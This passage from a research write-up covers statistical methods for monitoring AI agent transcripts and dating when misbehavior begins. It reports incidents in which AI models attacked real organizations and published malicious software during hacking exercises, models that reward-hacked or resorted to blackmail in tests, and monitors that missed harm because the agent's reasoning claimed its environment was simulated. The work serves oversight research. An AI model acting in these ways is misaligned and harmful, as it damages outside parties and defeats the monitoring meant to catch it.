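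Benjamini–Hochberg also assumes that the p-values are independent or positively related in a particular way. Transcripts from one agent often share tasks, tools and a judge, so this can be hard to verify. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, avoid the assumption with a procedure called e-BH. An e-value is a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when nothing is wrong, such as the auditor's stake at the end of a run. The procedure sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which

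$$e_{(k)} \ge \frac{m}{\alpha k},$$

and flags the first $k$ transcripts. As *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) explains, this is essentially Benjamini–Hochberg applied to $1/e$, but it is valid under any dependence.

But e-BH requires strong evidence. With ten transcripts, a single flag requires an e-value of at least 200, while five flags require at least 40 each. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) is one attempt to make the procedure catch more. An auditor also has to use the stake at the end of the run or when an alarm stopped it. The highest value the stake reached is not an e-value, because the auditor picks it with hindsight. E-valuator's estimated ratios aren't strictly e-values either, so e-BH's guarantee wouldn't automatically cover them.

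### Several monitors and several suspicions

An auditor who runs five monitors, for reward hacking, deception and three other problems, may flag up to 5% of clean transcripts if each monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate. Lowering each rate to 0.2% brings the maximum back to 1%, but setting each threshold then requires 1,497 clean runs instead of 299. The auditor can use fewer clean runs by putting the five scores on a common scale, taking the highest across all monitors and steps, and setting one threshold from that. With e-processes, the auditor can average the five monitors' values, and the result remains valid however the monitors are related.

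The monitors that an auditor tried and dropped are easier to overlook. An auditor who tests 20 judge prompts on the same archive and keeps the one with the most striking results has run 20 monitors. A threshold for the chosen prompt is valid only if the auditor sets it on clean runs that weren't used to choose the prompt. Gao fixes the monitor and its threshold before using the test data, and warns that the guarantee doesn't cover a series of redeployments in which each depends on earlier results.

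### When bad runs are rare

Suppose one transcript in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 80% of bad runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. In a million transcripts there are 100 bad ones, of which it catches 80. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. The share of correct flags is

$$\frac{80}{80 + 9{,}999} = 0.8\%,$$

or one in 126. To make half of the flags correct at the same recall, the auditor would need a false-alarm rate of 0.008%, which takes about 37,000 clean runs to certify.

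A monitor with a high AUROC may catch little misbehavior at such strict thresholds. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor predicted whether an agent would follow instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed them.

Reading transcripts in two stages, as in one search of 481 million, reduces false alarms. If a second monitor keeps 90% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones, 72 of the remaining 172 flags are correct, or 42%. This assumes the second monitor doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, but both could easily mistake an edit to an outdated test for misbehavior.

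### Dating the onset after an alarm

Controlling false alarms does not make the estimated onset more accurate. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, construct a set of plausible onsets after any detector raises an alarm. They treat every step up to the alarm as a candidate, then exclude a candidate if the steps just before it already look bad or if the steps from it onward still look clean.

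In the coding run, CUSUM raised its alarm at step 10 and dated the onset to step 8. Under the same assumptions (independent, normally distributed scores whose average rises by one standard deviation), the evidence against step 1 as the onset is a factor of 18, and the evidence against every other candidate is weaker. Excluding a candidate with 95% confidence through Ville's inequality requires a factor of at least 40, so the set of plausible onsets includes all ten steps. Saha and Ramdas also set thresholds by simulation, which often gives narrower sets, but ten noisy scores can't locate the onset very precisely.

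Their 95% guarantee applies only when the alarm comes at or after a real change. They prove that no set of steps up to the alarm can have a useful unconditional guarantee if the detector is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, because a false alarm has no earlier onset to find. If bad runs are so rare that only 0.8% of flags are correct, fewer than 1% of the flagged transcripts have an onset inside their interval, even when every interval has valid 95% coverage.

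*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finished runs known to have failed. It finds an unbroken stretch of steps that contains the decisive error with a chosen probability, called the coverage. A model scores how likely any stretch is to contain the error. The method trims steps from the start of the run until the score of the remainder falls to a threshold, does the same from the end, and keeps the steps that remain after both trims. It sets the threshold on labelled failed runs so that it keeps the known error often enough to reach the chosen coverage. This requires at least nine labelled runs for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%. A poor scoring model will produce long stretches. The coverage is an average over runs, and it assumes that every run contains a decisive error.

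Reading the most striking transcripts first creates another bias. Suppose two runs start misbehaving at step 50 and have identical scores from then on, but in one of them steps 46 to 49 happen to score slightly above CUSUM's allowance. That run's sum reaches a higher peak, so it ranks higher in the queue. Its last zero is at step 45, so CUSUM dates the onset to step 46, four steps too early. These early dates will be more common at the top of the queue than in the archive as a whole.

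The same selection affects intervals. Among 1,000 intervals with 95% coverage, about 50 miss the onset, and many of those could belong to the 20 transcripts the auditor reads first. A standard correction raises the coverage level to 1 − 0.05 × 20/1,000, or 99.9%, which makes the intervals wider. An auditor who wants to know when misbehavior typically starts should also read a random sample of the flagged transcripts.

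### Changes after calibration

Every threshold set from clean runs relies on future clean runs resembling them. Chen and colleagues state that their assumption rules out any systematic shift between past and future runs of the same kind. Xie considers exchangeability hard to justify for deployed systems, where users adapt and developers update models. Xie suggests that auditors may have to suspend a guarantee and rebuild it after such a change.

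A change of tasks alone can raise the false-alarm rate. In the test with planted instructions, Gao set thresholds on 100 clean cases for a 10% false-alarm rate and applied them to different tasks with the same agent. The monitors raised false alarms on 18.7% to 20% of the clean test cases. If the conditions had stayed the same, even the 18.7% rate would have had a probability of only about 0.2%. An acceptable average can also hide a high false-alarm rate on one kind of task. At the 5% setting, a monitor that read only the transcript had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14% on tasks involving Slack, a workplace messaging program.

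Longer runs also raise the false-alarm rate, even if the agent behaves no differently at each step. A threshold that gives false alarms on 1% of clean 50-step runs will give them on about 4% of a new agent's clean 200-step runs, if the four quarters of each run are independent. A new version of the judge can also raise the rate if it scores the same honest work more harshly. These changes affect e-processes too, because the odds of the bet depend on how often the monitor flags honest steps.

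An auditor can detect such a change by regularly running the monitor on fresh, hand-checked transcripts. If the true false alarm rate is 1% of clean runs, five or more alarms in 100 clean runs would happen by chance only about once in 300 checks. That result would justify setting a new threshold before anyone reads more of the queue.

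## Measuring whether the located step is correct

A method can identify the exact onset, miss it by one step, or miss it by 75 steps. How much each error matters depends on how the auditor will use the answer. A rule can score highly without using the transcript at all.

### Five measures

Suppose a method names the onset of reward hacking in five invented runs.

| Run | Length in steps | Labelled onset | Named step | Signed distance |
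|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 28 | −2 |
| D | 100 | 20 | 95 | +75 |
| E | 60 | 50 | 51 | +1 |

Exact-step accuracy is the share of runs in which the named step equals the label, here 1 of 5, or 20%. Accuracy within a tolerance of three steps is 4 of 5, or 80%. That tolerance accepts 7 of the 12 steps in run A but only 7 of the 100 in run D, so a tolerance score means little without the score of a random guess to compare it with.

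Signed distance is the named step minus the labelled onset, so a positive value means the named step is too late. The mean here is 15.4 steps and the median is 1. Nearly all of the mean comes from Run D, whose large error is not reflected in the median.

Detection delay applies to live monitors. If the named steps were alarms, the one in run C would be a false alarm, not a delay of −2, because it came before any misbehavior. The other four delays are 0, 1, 3 and 75 steps. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of detected bad runs in which the alert comes within a set number of steps after the agent goes wrong. With a window of three steps, that share is 3 of 5 here, or 60%. It would still be 60% if the monitor had missed five other bad runs, so it needs to be reported with recall. Across the paper's 9,429 coding-agent runs, this rate differed fourfold between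 rule-based detectors and detectors that interpret meaning, and accuracy, recall and F1 did not show the gap.

When the label is an interval, overlap is the number of steps in both intervals divided by the number in at least one. If goal drift covers steps 7 to 9 and the method marks 8 to 11, they share 2 of 5 steps, so the overlap is 0.4. Overlap gives no special credit for finding the onset, so marking steps 7 to 8 scores 0.67, the same as marking 8 to 9, which starts a step late. Overlap is most useful for runs with several episodes. *BenchShield* counts 419 separate episodes in its 314 hacked runs, so a method that named one step per run would miss at least a quarter of them.

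For debugging, accuracy within a tolerance is usually enough, because a developer will read the neighboring steps anyway. For live interruption, the useful measure is detection delay, reported with recall and the false-alarm rate. An auditor deciding which work to trust needs signed distance, because placing the onset too late does more harm than placing it too early. In the coding run, where the onset is step 9, naming step 7 makes the auditor recheck two honest steps, while naming step 11 leads the auditor to trust the clean test result at step 10.

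### Always naming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied task failures that produce no error or crash. Their agents serve simulated airline and retail customers in τ-bench, a benchmark where success depends on the final state of a database. On three of their five sets of failed runs, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. They also tried naming the step whose activations were furthest from those in successful runs.

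| Agent and domain | Failed runs | Random step | Last step | Most unusual activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, airline | 39 | 14% | 67% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 34 | 50% | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retail | 110 | 31% | 96% | 12% |

In the second row, 14 of the 34 runs have only one step, so any rule gets them right. On the other two sets, with Qwen and Gemma agents, the last-step rule scored only 15% and 41%.

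The rule does well because in most of these failures the agent gives up, often by handing the customer to a human. No action caused these failures, so Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up, which is almost always at the end of the transcript.

A judge that doesn't know this convention will look for an earlier cause. GPT-4o chose one of the first two steps in 18 of the 32 longer runs by the 70B agent. When the researchers explained the convention to another judge, Mistral Small 24B, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the 8B airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the 70B ones. Much of its apparent error had come from using a different definition. An auditor who scores a judge on reward hacking without telling it whether a stated intention counts could also mistake a difference in definitions for poor judgment.

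### Failures with a step that replay can confirm

Naagarajan and Streif use replay, which means restoring the database and running recorded actions on it again without calling the agent. They apply the agent's actions up to a given step, then the remaining correct actions, and check whether the database reaches the right final state. The decisive step is the first one after which the database can no longer reach that state. A wrong and irreversible change to a booking would qualify, but a transfer to a human would not, because it doesn't change the database.

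Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had a decisive step, where the agent put the goal out of reach. These were 56 of the 154 airline failures and 10 of the 442 retail failures. Replay worked on the other 530, but the agent never put the goal out of reach in those runs, so there was no decisive step to confirm.

On 38 failures with a confirmed step, the best positional rule was right 44% of the time and a random step 43%. The confirmed steps came 42% of the way through on average, instead of near the end. The sample is small, and a random step is right this often because the runs are very short, but naming the last step no longer had an advantage.

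The share of failures with a confirmed step varies widely. It was 87% for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks from a newer version of the benchmark and 8% for a coding agent on 198 failed software repairs. The coding figure depends heavily on how recoverability is judged. For the 8% figure, a run counted as recoverable if adding the reference repair made the tests pass. When the researchers checked only whether the repair could still be applied to the changed files, 52% of the runs counted as beyond recovery.

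Replay is usually the wrong test for reward hacking. In the coding run, a corrected function would still pass sound hidden tests after step 9, so replay would not reveal a decisive step even though the agent has tampered with a test.

### Gain over position

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting how much a method gains over the best rule that uses position alone:

$$L = \text{Acc}(\text{method}) - \text{Acc}(\text{best positional rule}).$$

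The candidate rules are to always choose the first, middle or last step, with a random guess for reference. To avoid rewarding a lucky rule, the best one is picked on a random half of the runs and scored on the other half, and the results are averaged over many such splits. In the second row of the table, the activation method scores 53, which is 35 points below the chosen rule's 88.

A small gain also needs a test that compares the two methods on the same runs. On the 58 long Who&When runs, a simple text-based method was right in 10 and the last-step rule in 7. Only three runs had one method right and the other wrong, and all three favored the text-based method. If the two were equally good, all three would favor it one time in eight, so the five-point gain is weak evidence that it is better. When there are many methods, the last part of the correction is to apply Benjamini–Hochberg across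 all the comparisons.

Six of 30 comparisons survived, all of them involving language models that looked for the first wrong step in written mathematical solutions, where position helps little. None of the methods that Naagarajan and Streif ran on agent transcripts survived.

Published systems did better, with six of ten results on Who&When passing a similar test. One system, RAFFLES, reached 51.6% accuracy on the short runs, compared with 15.9% for always naming the first step. The best result from the benchmark's original paper, 25.4%, did not pass.

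The choice of positional rule also matters. Always naming the second step scores 26.0% on those short runs, which beats that original result. RAFFLES and two other specialist systems score well above that, as does GPT-5.6 Terra, at 52% in a separate test. Some systems therefore have skill at locating failures, but a low score alone is not evidence of that skill. A method that gains nothing over a positional rule may still be using the text, especially where the last-step rule is right 96% of the time and the most a method can gain is four points.

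### Detecting failed runs without labels

A run's length is a similar shortcut for deciding whether the run failed at all. Naagarajan and Streif scored each of 660 runs, 64 of them successful, by the largest distance between any step's activations and the average of the successful runs.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 |
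| Text embedding | 0.551 |
| Prompted judge, Mistral Small 24B | 0.433 |

Activations did best, but some of their advantage came from length. With the effect of length removed, they scored 0.679. On failures without any tool error, in a partly different set of runs, they scored 0.624.

The text embedding's score depended on which model simulated the customer. It fell from 0.805 with GPT-4o to 0.547 with an open model, even though the agent's settings were unchanged, while the score from activations rose from 0.781 to 0.810. A text monitor that does well with one simulated user may therefore do badly with another, or with real people.

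Failure labels added almost nothing when the researchers combined activations, text and tool errors. Weights tuned on labelled runs gave an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.859 for equal weights. That comparison had only 21 successful runs, so labels might still help in a larger collection.

Even the combined detector is suited only to ranking runs for review. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that, at a 10% false-alarm rate per transcript, 25% of its flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. The activation score located steps poorly, as the earlier table shows, so a good AUROC for whole runs is not evidence that the highest-scoring step is the onset.

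### Rerunning the agent

On failed coding runs, *VERSE* (2026) found that reading a transcript identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than it identifies the step where the failure began. A stronger check than reading is to change the suspected step, let the agent continue, and see whether the outcome changes.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this check to score diagnoses of task failures in a simulated back office. A model reads a failed run, 66 steps long on average, and names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the exact state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue, five times over. The score is

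$$\frac{\text{successes with the replacement}}{5} - \frac{\text{successes with the original action}}{5}.$$

The second term, the success rate when the original action is repeated, serves as a control because agents often recover without help. Reruns that repeated the original action at random steps succeeded 28% of the time. In one run, all five reruns succeeded with a faulty customer email at step 43 replaced, and one of five succeeded with the original email, for a score of 80 points.

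*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser standard, counting a step as responsible if any of several replacements turns failure into success. If an agent recovers by itself 28% of the time, at least one of five useless replacements would appear to work 81% of the time.

*ReplayRCA* tested 13 models. The best scored 51 points, and no difference between models was significant after correction. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45 points to 28 when it had to choose the last step, so choosing the last step is a poor shortcut here. The lower score was still more than half of the original, partly because some runs lacked only a final action.

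Canale and Soulis also ranked the models by how often they chose the step that most other models chose. GPT-6 Astra came first in that ranking and eighth in repair, and the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.43. They conclude that agreeing with other models on a step and repairing a run are different abilities. That is plausible, but the repair ranking is so noisy that the correlation would fall well short of 1 even if both rankings measured the same ability.

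A repair can work at a step other than the one where the misbehavior began. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, either making it read the policy at step 5 or correcting the payment at step 40 could lead to the correct refund.

Skill at locating errors in hindsight may not carry over to live monitoring. When GPT-6.1 Sol supervised the same failing runs live, with one chance to replace an irreversible action, its score dropped from 45 points to 31, the lowest of five supervisors. It often intervened early by making the agent read something, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later. The other three models tested in both roles showed no significant gap.

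### How the chance of misbehavior rises

For misbehavior, an auditor can rerun the agent from several points before the suspected onset without editing its actions. If $h_i$ is the chance of misbehavior when the agent continues after step $i$, then step $i$ raises that chance by $h_i - h_{i-1}$. Suppose 20 reruns from each of five points in the coding run give these results.

| Reruns continue after step | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
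|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an edited test | 2 | 3 | 9 | 17 | 20 |
| Share | 10% | 15% | 45% | 85% | 100% |

The failed repair at steps 6 and 7 raises the chance of misbehavior by 30 percentage points, and opening the test file at step 8 raises it by 40. Replay therefore identifies the failed repair as a trigger and opening the file as a turning point. It can't determine whether the onset is step 8 or step 9, because that depends on how onset is defined.

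In a January 2026 research report, Gerson and Aditya applied this method to real reward hacking. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 played tic-tac-toe on a large board against a very strong opponent, and could trade points for a hint or tamper with the game. The researchers reran four of o3's games, 20 times from before each action and 20 times from after it.

In the two games where o3 had hacked, the most influential action was an early attempt to read the opponent's code. The attempt returned an error and gave o3 no useful information, but hacking still became more likely relative to taking a hint. A labeller would probably consider the attempt harmless. The researchers found no clear turning point for GPT-5.

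Twenty reruns per step give noisy estimates. In a 200-step run where the chance of hacking stayed at 50%, the largest apparent rise would be around 40 percentage points by luck alone. Estimating each rise to within 10 percentage points would take about 190 reruns per step, or 38,000 for the run.

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* reduces the cost by replaying a random sample of steps and using the results to correct a predictor. If $d$ is the predicted effect of a step, $D$ the effect seen in replay and $q$ the chance of selecting that step, the estimate for a selected step is

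$$d + \frac{D-d}{q},$$

and an unselected step keeps the estimate $d$. With a prediction of 0.1, a replayed effect of 0.3 and a selection chance of 25%, the estimate is 0.9 if the step is selected and 0.1 if it isn't. The average is the correct 0.3, but neither value is close to it. This approach (2026) is therefore better suited to averages over many steps than to finding the onset in one transcript.

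Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that rerunning from an early step also resamples every later decision, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah's rule picks the latest step at which a new decision changes the outcome by more than the margin of error. In the invented reruns that is step 9, because 3 of the 20 runs that continued after step 8 avoided the hack. Shah tested the rule only on synthetic models with known causes. The step it picks can also depend on the number of reruns, since more reruns reveal smaller effects at later steps.

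### Restoring the environment

Replay requires the same agent and an environment the auditor can reset to an earlier state. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, repeating the recorded actions failed to reproduce the original error in 15 of 80 cases, and the researchers had to rebuild those states by hand. Replay is harder when the agent sends real emails or payments, because every rerun would send them again unless the auditor replaced those tools with simulated ones.

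More reruns won't make up for a poorly restored project, because averaging reduces random noise but generally can't remove a systematic shift (*Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, 2026). If the restored project lacks the file that led the agent to hack, the estimated chance of a hack will be too low even after a thousand reruns.

A passage can look incriminating without causing the behavior. In *Thought Branches* (2025), models in test scenarios sometimes resorted to blackmail, but the sentences about self-preservation in their reasoning had little effect on whether they did. Finding the cause of an act also doesn't establish the agent's intent, because, as *Model Incrimination* points out, a concerning action can result from confusion.

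### Human labels, inserted errors and replay

Human labels are the most direct way to apply a definition such as "the first forbidden act" to a natural run, but annotators can disagree. At the 40% agreement found on LongRCA Bench, a method as good as a second annotator would score only about 40% against the first. A method's accuracy is therefore hard to judge without knowing how often annotators agree.

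When an error is deliberately inserted into a transcript, its location is certain, but someone still has to confirm that the inserted act is misbehavior. For HackBench, the collection of hacked research runs in *Aligning Autoresearch*, two language models and then people audited the insertions. High scores on inserted errors also may not carry over to natural errors, as Dubey found.

Replaying a run tests causes instead of relying on a reader's opinion, but it works best on behavior that recurs. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely recovered from when restarted. A similar filter would discard a hack that occurs in one run out of 100, even if an auditor badly needs to understand it.

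For reward hacking, the main test should be natural runs that humans have labelled using a written definition. Inserted hacks can show which kinds of hack a method misses and where in the transcript it misses them. Replay is practical for a few disputed cases. For example, if one labeller chooses step 8 of the coding run and another chooses step 9, 40 reruns can show whether opening the test file made the edit more likely.

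## Tests against known incidents

An auditor can also test a method on a run already known to contain misbehavior from other evidence, such as a complaint from the victim. The auditor hides the answer and mixes the run with honest runs of the same task, so that a method that flags everything won't pass. The auditor then checks whether the method flags the run with the misbehavior, and at which step.

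The best public material for this test is a set of four incidents, disclosed by Anthropic in 2026, in which its models got into real organizations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. In these cybersecurity exercises, an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of secret data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic describes the misbehavior as recklessness and biased reasoning. The models pursued the task they were given and didn't try to hide their actions, so these incidents are not typical cases of reward hacking or deception.

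### Two searches of the archive

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search, which began on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The search covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had identified three incidents across six runs. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

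The search missed a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had relied on AI agents to search quickly, and the agents overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They scanned it and found an incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

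The first search therefore seems to have failed at choosing which transcripts to read, not at judging the ones it read. If a collection includes 90% of the bad runs, a filter keeps 90% of those, and a judge recognizes 90% of those the filter keeps, the search finds only 73% of the bad runs. Testing a monitor on a transcript already known to be bad measures only the judging step.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and the logs of sub-agents. An initial filter selected 9.2 million transcripts, about one in 52, that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 9.2 million Claude flagged. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have left about 9,200 transcripts for people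 to check.

The result also depends on the severity threshold. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published a month later, describes milder cases, such as models working around restrictions on data or submitting sensitive forms on real websites. In one case reported by the news agency IANS in *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to remember someone in the area. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe, so they don't contradict the September result, but an auditor looking for all misbehavior would also need to find them.

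### Where the runs turned

Anthropic numbers the actions in the runs it studied in depth, so an auditor can compare possible onsets.

| Model | Actions in the run | First sign that the internet or target was real | First serious harm to outsiders | Later recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,881 | Reaches the internet at 30, remarks on it at 81 | Publishes malicious software between 1,395 and 1,450 | None that lasted |
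| Internal research model | 1,329 | Notes a genuine security certificate at 613 | Begins breaking into an outside system at about 772 | Recognizes a real company at 1,238 and stops |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2,074 | Calls the target a real website at 1,820 | Attacks a real company between 1,816 and 1,838 | Already knew, and continued |

The Mythos 5 run has the widest range of defensible onsets. Between actions 60 and 69, the model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. At action 81, it remarked that PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it reasoned that publishing there would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. It worked on the plan for more than 1,300 further actions before the package went online, and 15 outside systems installed it.

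Dating the onset to the decision places it about 4% of the way through the run, while dating it to publication places it at 74%. A monitor that first raised an alarm at action 700 would be more than 600 actions late if the onset is the decision and about 700 early if it is publication. Actions 60 to 82 seem the most useful label for the onset, because by action 82 the model had stated why the plan would be wrong if the internet were real, and it then continued without systematically testing whether it was real.

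In the Opus 4.7 run, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking a simulated company, as instructed. It then found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that instead. The kind of work hardly changed, so a measurement would probably have to record each action's target to reveal the onset.

When Anthropic reran the research model from its recognition at action 1,238, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. Anthropic had cited the original stop as an encouraging sign in July, before the reruns. The recognition label is correct for the original run, but it is weak evidence of what the model would usually do.

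Anthropic has examined the fourth incident only briefly and gives no full timeline. In that run, the model tried to abandon the task when its target became unreachable, but the command to do so didn't work. At actions 904 and 911 it raised the possibility that the systems it had found were unrelated to the exercise, but otherwise it treated them as part of it.

Anthropic also released the Mythos 5 transcript, which gives outside researchers a real case for testing their methods. But the published timeline contains the answers, so a judge whose training data covers the incident may recognize it instead of locating the onset from the evidence.

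### Monitors tested on the same runs

Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. One was its offline monitor, in which Claude Opus 4.8 reads transcripts and a second stage filters the flags. Another was auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding product that blocks dangerous actions before they happen. Anthropic also tested the cyber classifiers, which are meant to stop customers from using Claude for hacking.

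| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, with the agent's reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | Caught, probably only because the model described the harm | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack |
| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | About 50% flagged | No flags | – |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 7% blocked | 55% blocked |
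| Cyber classifiers, actions only | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged |

The 1% figure is the most worrying result. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the agent's actions as permitted. Removing the reasoning raised the share of actions flagged to about half.

Removing the reasoning everywhere would be a mistake, though. The research model's actions and their results didn't trigger the monitor, and Anthropic thinks it would have missed that incident if the model hadn't noticed the harm and written about it. An auditor can run the monitor with and without the reasoning, then read the steps that only one version flags. If only the version without reasoning flags a step, the agent's explanation may have made the step look acceptable.

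These percentages are per action, not per run. One percent of 1,881 actions is about 19 flags, so a rule that flags a run after any flagged action would have caught Mythos 5. Anthropic still judges that its monitor would probably have missed the incident. Whether 19 flags stand out depends on how many the monitor raises in an honest exercise of the same length, and Anthropic doesn't report that figure. The 50% figure needs the same comparison, because without the reasoning an authorized hacking exercise also looks like a series of attacks.

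The cyber classifiers show why a test needs honest runs. They would have stopped all three incidents within the first 7,000 tokens, before the model had done anything wrong, because the instructions describe a hacking exercise. Even when they scored only the actions, they flagged many turns from before the models reached the internet. A test of detection alone would give them a perfect score, even though their first flag doesn't locate the start of the misbehavior.

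Anthropic also reports that its new live monitors reliably catch these behaviors. It built those monitors in response to the incidents, so success on them is weak evidence that the monitors would catch something new. None of the published results gives the position of the first correct flag, so they don't measure how well any monitor locates an onset.

### Four known cases out of four

The wider search found all four known incidents, which sounds like perfect recall. If a search finds each incident independently with probability $r$, it finds all four with probability $r^4$. The lowest recall compatible with that result, at one-sided 95% confidence, satisfies

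$$r^4 = 0.05, \qquad r = 0.47.$$

A search that misses more than half of all incidents could therefore still find these four. More cases would raise the bound slowly.

| Known cases, all found | Lowest compatible recall |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Even the 47% bound is too high, because the incidents were not independent. All four happened in exercises from the same outside company, where a configuration mistake had left internet access open. If finding one made finding the others certain, they would count as a single case, and the bound would fall to 5%. Counting the seven affected runs instead of the four incidents would raise the bound to 65%, but four of those runs attacked a single company in the same exercise, so they were not independent either.

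The search team also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, which all four runs were certain to contain. That stage might have filtered out other misbehavior, such as a reward hack inside a sealed test environment. A team can adjust a filter until it catches every known case, even if the filter has poor recall on unknown ones, so the bound doesn't apply to a search designed this way.

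The fourth incident was a better test of the July search because the search could not have been adapted to it. Counting it as a miss gives a recall of three out of four, with a lower bound of about 25% even if the cases were independent.

A failure on a known case can be much more informative than a success. The Mythos 5 run was enough on its own to show that an agent's reasoning can stop a monitor from raising an alarm.

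### Incidents that nobody has found

Known incidents are a biased sample because someone had to find them. Suppose there are 100 incidents, 60 conspicuous and 40 quiet, and an earlier monitor catches 90% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the quiet ones. It finds 54 conspicuous and 4 quiet incidents, so 58 become known. A new monitor with the same detection rates, but independent errors within each group, would catch about 49 of those 58, or 84%, but only 58% of all 100.

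Human review can add to this bias. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that before the incidents, the company generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had ended. It also reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. If mistakes like these cause problematic transcripts to be labeled clean in a test set, a monitor that correctly flags them will score worse than one that misses them.

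Cases found by another organization are less exposed to this problem. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations during the institute's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so the cause differed from that of Anthropic's four incidents.

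Those nine runs would make a better test of a monitor developed on the earlier four, and the other 34 could serve as comparisons once someone had checked them. If the nine runs were independent, finding all of them would still show only that recall is at least 72%. The real bound would be lower because they share a model and a testing organization.

### Onsets placed in hindsight

Knowing how a run ended can make earlier steps look worse than they were. At actions 58 to 60, Mythos 5 remarked that some services would be useful whether they were real or simulated. Anthropic found five such remarks in the run and considers them a possible sign of indifference, but notes that the model made none of them while considering a harmful action. A labeller who knows about the malicious package could easily date the onset of misbehavior to one of these remarks.

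Anthropic's account of the incident also changed within six weeks. In July, it judged the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. In September, it withdrew that judgment and said it should not have inferred the models' beliefs solely from what they wrote. A labeller working from the July account might have placed the onset of misbehavior in the Mythos 5 run no earlier than when the package went online, or found no misbehavior at all.

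One of the September comparisons may overstate how clear it should have been to the model that the systems were real. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real in only 1% of actions. But the copies were asked directly, which the original model was not, and they had not seen the instructions denying internet access. Hacking exercises also often include realistic details. The gap is large enough to suggest bias, but its exact size is not a reliable measure of that bias.

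A fairer way to establish what the model knew at each point is to use only the transcript up to then. Anthropic paused the transcript at many actions and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Acknowledgment peaked at about 88% of answers shortly after the model committed to the plan, then fell to about 15% by action 250. This supports an early onset, although Anthropic found that the wording of such questions changed the answers.

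Human labellers can work under the same restriction, reading a transcript one step at a time, without seeing the ending, and marking the first step they would report. If the set also contained honest runs of the same exercise, the labellers couldn't assume that something was about to go wrong. A second group could label the complete runs. The difference between the two groups' onsets would measure how much the ending influenced the labels.

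### Reviews by outside investigators

Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. No result appears to have been published by early December 2026. A separate METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on a company risk report, so it can't be used to check where any run went wrong.

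The investigation of the Hugging Face breach gives a better idea of what outsiders can do. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked with about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

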